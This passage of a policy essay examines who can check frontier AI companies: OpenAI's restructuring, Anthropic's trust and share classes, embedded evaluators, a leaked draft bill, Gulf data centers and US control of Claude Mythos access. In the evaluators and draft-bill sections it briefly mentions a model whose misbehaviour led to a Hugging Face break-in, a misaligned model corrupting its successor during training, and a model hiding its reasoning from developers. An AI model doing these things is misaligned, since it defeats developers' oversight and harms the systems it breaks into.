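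OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the nonprofit and could have gone to court. The attorneys general later attached safety conditions to the restructuring. OpenAI's own directors could not have enforced these concessions in 2023. Employees could threaten to leave for Microsoft, but they could not take OpenAI's charitable assets with them.

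The new arrangement does not reassure Fried. He told Gioino that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and that Altman selected the current board. He expects no drama soon, but thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it made a stock market listing difficult. The safety committee's veto is a real power on paper, but a smaller one than the board had in 2023.

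### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to design a sturdier structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) adds that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI."

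The trust influences Anthropic by choosing directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), it would fill one of five board seats at first and a majority over time. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven and gave the trust four seats. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026.

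But one of them resigned in May, and loops found that the trust had still not replaced him in early October. For about five months, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the rules at the time let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Nobody has reported that the two groups disagreed. Choosing directors is the trust's main power, so it is odd that it left the seat empty when it could have filled it.

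Even with all four seats filled, the trustees can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus expressly denies them authority over strategy or daily management. According to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, the trust can stop some company decisions. It would presumably do so through its directors. Loops writes that the trust must get advance notice of certain actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so it could ask its directors to object. If they refused, it could replace them, though a dangerous model might be in use by then.

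### What the stock market listing altered

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of stock. Only Class A was for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
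|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

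The biggest change is the founders' single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote no matter how much Class A stock the company sells. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan. Four people can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow the Class A vote, according to Popular AI. The special share starts to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

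This protects Anthropic from impatient investors, which matters if it wants to spend time and money on safety. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run, which might have been harder for a company controlled by ordinary shareholders. But management made that decision, so the delay shows that the structure allows caution, not that the trust can require it.

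The listing also seems to have changed who can end the trust. In June, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of investors could do so and remove its directors. Fried thought this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared for their jobs would not push too hard. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, took almost the opposite view of the same power. It also complained that Anthropic had not published the details, and in October loops was still asking for the trust agreement.

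*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the new prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the people best placed to defeat the trust are the managers it is supposed to check and the staff who work for them. They could do it with a vote, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff had to threaten to wreck the company to get their way in 2023. A vote would at least be orderly, and Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most investors do. But anyone who worries about a company's leaders gaining too much power should not be reassured by a check that those leaders can remove with their employees' help.

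Because the trust has power over the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some normal rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, says that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. She is Dario Amodei's sister and also chairs the board. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members may be excellent at spotting conflicts of interest but still need help judging whether a model is dangerous.

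Business partners with no votes may have influence too. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the listing. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's computing equipment and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either. Anthropic is less exposed to such pressure than OpenAI was, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it can't stay on bad terms with its suppliers for long.

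### Inspectors inside the companies

Directors can act only on what they know, and most of that comes from management. Embedded evaluators are meant to fix part of this problem. Apollo Research argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also try to corrupt its successor during training. An inspector watching the training has some chance of noticing that, and perhaps of noticing an executive who tried the same thing.

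In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and that its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic has a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help a hacker. But even if the rules for redaction are narrow, the company under inspection shouldn't make the final decision about what is too sensitive to publish.

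OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group examines an agreed topic, so it can miss a problem that nobody thought to include. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups and says OpenAI deserves credit for doing this voluntarily, but he also says it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

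If a company ignores a finding, the evaluators can publish it and hope that others act, but they can't delay a release, impose a fine or stop a training run. Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's evaluators, admits in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them in public. That would make a bad finding harder to ignore, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

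### Karpf's objection and the case for going first

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they fear heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects AI evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

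Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that while doing similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply to join the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. Anthropic's stated criteria bar evaluators from holding its equity or depending on it financially, but evaluators could still be influenced by the hope of being hired there. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

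The history of American banking mostly supports Karpf. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from growing until it improved its management. The limit lasted seven years. No evaluator can do anything like that to an AI company. But penalties only help if inspectors are willing to use them. Wells Fargo had government examiners on its premises while the fake accounts were spreading, and their agency later admitted that it had known of hundreds of complaints in 2010 and done too little.

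Defenders can reply that somebody has to go first. Amodei presented Anthropic's commitment as a step that governments should require other frontier companies to match. A regulator starting from nothing would need staff who understand frontier models, a workable idea of what access those staff need, and rules for protecting secrets. Voluntary inspections can provide all three, and METR's experience could save a future agency a year or two of mistakes.

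That is a good reason to welcome the evaluators, but companies can also cite voluntary inspections as proof that they don't need a law. The laws they ask for are the best evidence of which is happening.

### What Anthropic's draft bill would let government block

On October 16, the day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it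 called "not precise enough."

Requiring a court's approval is a sensible safeguard against officials who want to hurt a company for other reasons. Anthropic had spent the year fighting a government that punished it over a four-page memo. The problem is the word "imminent." Suppose METR found that a model was hiding some of its reasoning from its developers and was about to help train the next one. Alarming as that would be, a government lawyer would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was about to happen, and by the time the lawyer could, a court order might be too late. The bill would therefore do least about slow dangers like hidden loyalties, which embedded evaluators are best placed to find.

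The plan Amodei published on November 30 was tougher, because its test for blocking a model was unacceptable risk rather than imminent catastrophe. This is some evidence for the defenders' reply, since Anthropic's chief executive was asking for more legal control six weeks after the leak, though the backlash may have influenced him. The essay isn't binding, and the positions Anthropic's lobbyists take when Congress starts to negotiate will show which version the company means.

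### Who can stop a company from outside

Companies and states differ in kind, and the difference matters because a state can stop a company by force of law. Nobody inside OpenAI overruled its chief executive for more than five days. Anthropic's trust has better rules, but Fried said in June that nothing had yet tested it, and the founders may now be able to defeat it with their employees' help. Evaluators can only warn the public. But the attorneys general of two US states changed what OpenAI was allowed to become, because they could take it to court.

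Regulators already have some of the necessary power. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm under existing law. But officials can only act on harms they know about, and they know least about how a company uses its best models in private. A law that gave embedded evaluators a right of access and required them to report serious findings to an agency with the power to act would close much of that gap.

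It would also make the government stronger, because a president who could halt any model could threaten to halt those of a company that refused to help with surveillance. So a defender who says that states can control AI companies has to explain who controls the state, a question the reply about a bloc was partly supposed to avoid. The safest arrangement would probably split the job among inspectors who report problems, an agency that decides whether to act, and a court that can quickly overturn the decision.

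Even that would protect Americans far better than it would protect their allies. A foreign government can ban an American model from its own market, but it can't send inspectors to San Francisco or stop what a company does there. It may also depend on the same company for access to the strongest models.

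## Who belongs to the bloc: Gulf data centers and access to Claude Mythos

If allied governments depend on American companies for the strongest AI, and Washington can control those companies, then a lead for democracies may simply be an American lead. The reply about a bloc of states holds only if several governments share the power and can refuse one another. Two cases test this condition. In the Persian Gulf, American companies are helping two monarchies build some of the largest data centers in the world. And in 2026, Anthropic and the US government decided between themselves which allies could use Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

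### The coalition on paper

Amodei gave his fullest account of the coalition in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules so that companies could follow compatible standards everywhere. They would also defend one another by sharing intelligence and producing enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses between them. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he wants in the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the same standards.

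The condition on repression makes this a better plan than the 2024 entente. But Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a country meets the standards, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them. Japan and Germany seem unlikely to expel the United States for buying location data on its own citizens. His list of things to share also leaves out the AI models. He promises that each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", presumably to reassure small countries, but the United States would also keep authority over its export laws and could still use them to cut those countries off.

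The scenario Anthropic hopes for in its May 2026 paper is more openly American. In it, a few companies lead the world in AI, and all of them are in the United States. Allies supply chip technology, buy American AI and help set global norms. They might do very well, but Americans would make the decisions about the strongest models.

Washington already leads a coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the AI supply chain. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and the think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) lists Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as members, along with three non-democracies, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kazakhstan. The American official Jacob Helberg calls Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", according to The Tech Capital. That seems accurate, since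 a country gets in because of what it can supply, however it treats its people. Members also commit to very little. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as non-binding and finds no new semiconductor policies in it.

### Data centers for two monarchies

President Trump and the president of the UAE unveiled plans for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 builds the campus, American companies help operate it, and only American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters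 report. Saudi Arabia's plans are at an earlier stage.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | G42 | Humain |
| Who controls the builder | Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser and the president's brother | The state's Public Investment Fund |
| Planned size | 5 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, over 6 by 2034 |
| Progress in late 2026 | First 0.2 gigawatts due in December | First 0.1 gigawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus under construction |
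| American chips | No license needed until 2027 | License needed |

The Saudi targets and the licensing rules come from Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026), and the Saudi construction news comes from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain also has American customers. In October it added plans for another 84 megawatts, including 50 for a US company it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

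The Gulf data centers are large enough to matter. OpenAI will use Stargate UAE, the first part of the Emirati campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the site's first two buildings will have as much computing power as 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about five times as many as needed to train one of Anthropic's 2026 models in two months. Epoch AI expects the site to be eight times as large by early 2028, though it relies partly on satellite pictures from November 2025. It also thinks G42 will probably own the chips.

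Amodei has sought money from the Gulf despite his worries about the region. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi investment. But in a 2025 memo to staff that leaked to WIRED, he wrote that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder reported that he said he wasn't thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, helped lead another in February 2026.

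Taking Gulf investment is less dangerous than putting data centers in the Gulf, because a small shareholder can't run Claude. But a company that hopes for more money has a reason not to offend the investor. OpenAI may soon have several such reasons, with Abu Dhabi as its landlord, customer and investor. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements covering Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies, while Gulf funds were discussing a share in its next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

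Amodei's published worry about data centers abroad is that a government could seize the machines. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, he accepts that these data centers could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and he sees little risk unless they are very large. He still advises caution about putting very large ones in countries where the rule of law is weak, and he surely had a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in mind.

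Defenders of the projects argue, with good reason, that the Gulf states have money and energy, are determined to have AI, and can turn to China if America refuses them. Huawei's data centers could then spread across the region, as they do in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028. By agreeing to the projects, Washington got the UAE to give up its AI ties with China and kept some leverage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at McLarty Associates, told Hancock that G42 hopes such a sale will preserve its access to chips after 2027. A government that seized a data center would lose access to new chips, and the stolen ones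 would be out of date within a few years.

The weak point in this argument is the threat to turn to China. Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want most of it themselves. Anyone who thinks the export controls are working has reason to doubt that China could fill the Gulf with data centers. Washington could therefore have asked for more than it did.

In particular, it could have asked for limits on repression. The published terms cover keeping chips and technology away from China, but not how the UAE may use AI on its own people. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, has said the project will be big enough to connect every Emirati government agency to the best models. The UAE has jailed the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor since 2017, after someone tried to break into his phone with commercial spyware. The UAE is getting the chips even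 though it would not meet the standard in Amodei's June proposal.

The power to refuse is divided in the Gulf, but mostly between Washington, a few companies and two ruling families. Emirati citizens and America's democratic allies have no say. Washington can stop sending chips, although it can't easily take back those already installed. OpenAI can decline to expand. The UAE can refuse to host or invest, and if it broke with Washington, it could seize the machines. Even if OpenAI locked its models, the Emirati government could run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download.

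In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. The Straits Times reports that the UAE now plans to spread the campus over several sites, add air defenses and put some facilities underground or inside mountains. That is a sensible response to Iran, but it would also make the machines harder for the United States to disable if the UAE government took them over.

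### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws in critical software. Criminals could have used the same ability to attack, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the early partners. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications for the US government.

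Limiting access to Mythos made sense, and countries without access still benefited. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects hospitals in Lyon as well as Chicago. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

But an American company, Anthropic, decided which governments could examine Claude Mythos, the most dangerous hacking tool of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute could test it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was not among the first partners, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. Daniel Privitera, who runs the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier AI. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how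 to handle such risks, according to The Decoder.

The US government soon became involved in the choice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Late April | A plan to add about 70 more stalls | The White House |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, may join | Anthropic, after weeks of work with the government |
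| June 12 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 go offline for everyone | The Commerce Department |
| Late June | Some American organizations get Mythos 5 back | The Commerce Department |
| June 30 | The controls end, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day | The Commerce Department |
| November | Vetted organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |

In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to about 120 organizations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that compute was "not a constraint". The company still waited until June to expand access, and then to a larger group of organizations.

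Ten days later, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, including its own employees, from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and from Fable 5, a publicly available version with extra safeguards. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the company could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

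Officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. The government never published the order, so outsiders could not judge for themselves. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the order probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department impose export rules on a company by private letter, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

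Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the order treated British citizens the same as Chinese citizens. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations first, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

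A defender can fairly say that this interruption was short. It didn't affect Anthropic's older models, so Glasswing partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. People who fear powerful AI companies should also welcome the government's ability to stop one within hours.

But the dispute ended with Anthropic and the government closer together. Anthropic agreed to cooperate with Washington on security for its future models and to report malicious activity, and it offered the government more early access. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though Sam Altman said he didn't think the process was ideal.

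In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to sell to the government. In this case Anthropic wanted to sell, and the government could block it. Allies had no comparable power over either Anthropic or the government. They could ban Claude from their own markets, but that threat is useless for a country seeking access.

### What the allies could withhold

American AI companies do depend on some allies for chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses those machines to make nearly all of Nvidia's best chips, South Korean companies make most of the special memory that goes with them, and Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and chemicals. Anthropic's paper credits companies in all four places with helping to build the lead in compute. If any of the four stopped cooperating, American companies would eventually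 run short of new chips.

The June order took effect in an evening, but an embargo would work slowly because American companies would keep their existing chips and data centers for years. Most of ASML's customers' factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would hurt both before it hurt California. ASML's machines also contain important American parts, so Washington could retaliate. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for much of their defense. Taiwan relies on it to deter a Chinese invasion, so it would be irrational for its government to cut off Nvidia because Anthropic had cut off a Taiwanese bank.

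Allies have mostly used this power on Washington's behalf. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely because the United States pressed it to. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls further. The chipmaking allies could have asked for guaranteed access to American models in exchange, but no public agreement gives them that. The UAE bargained harder, even though it has less to offer that America can't get elsewhere.

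A threat to stop cooperating would work better in a negotiation than in a crisis. The Dutch and Japanese governments could say now that they will keep enforcing controls on China only as part of an agreement that also protects their access to AI. This would not require them to stop any shipments to Taiwan.

### What would make it a bloc

Leopold Aschenbrenner's model for an AI coalition, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, shows how weak a promise between leaders can be. In return for its research, Britain got a veto over American use of the bomb. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the secret agreement, banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Britain still had a claim to half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In 1948 it gave up most of that share and its veto in return for a limited exchange of information. It had to build its own bomb, and full cooperation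 resumed only in 1958.

Sharing inputs therefore did not give Britain a share of the power, and it isn't enough for the chipmaking allies either. They would also need guaranteed access and a part in the decisions. A treaty could require Washington to give allies notice before cutting them off, except in an emergency. Emergency orders would lapse after a few days unless several governments agreed to extend them. Under such a treaty, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable on the evening of June 12, but it would have had to show London and Tokyo its evidence that week.

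Allies could also keep working copies of the models in their own data centers so that an order from Washington couldn't switch them off overnight, though the copies would miss later improvements. Chinese spies would be tempted to steal the copies, which is a serious drawback for a coalition whose purpose is to stay ahead. Starting with a few well-defended sites under joint guard might be reasonable.

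None of this would let an ally stop Washington from misusing AI. Allies could do that only if the members decided together on some uses, such as large cyberattacks or new kinds of autonomous weapons, as the United States and Britain were once supposed to do with the atomic bomb. American officials would object that a committee is too slow in a war, and sometimes they would be right. But if only the United States has a veto, the coalition adds the allies' chip factories, money and markets to the power of the American government and its companies, and gives the allies very little control in return.

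Allies that want a better deal should ask for it soon. Anthropic expects AI to speed up semiconductor research, and if an American AI learned to design a substitute for ASML's machines, the Dutch would lose their best bargaining chip.
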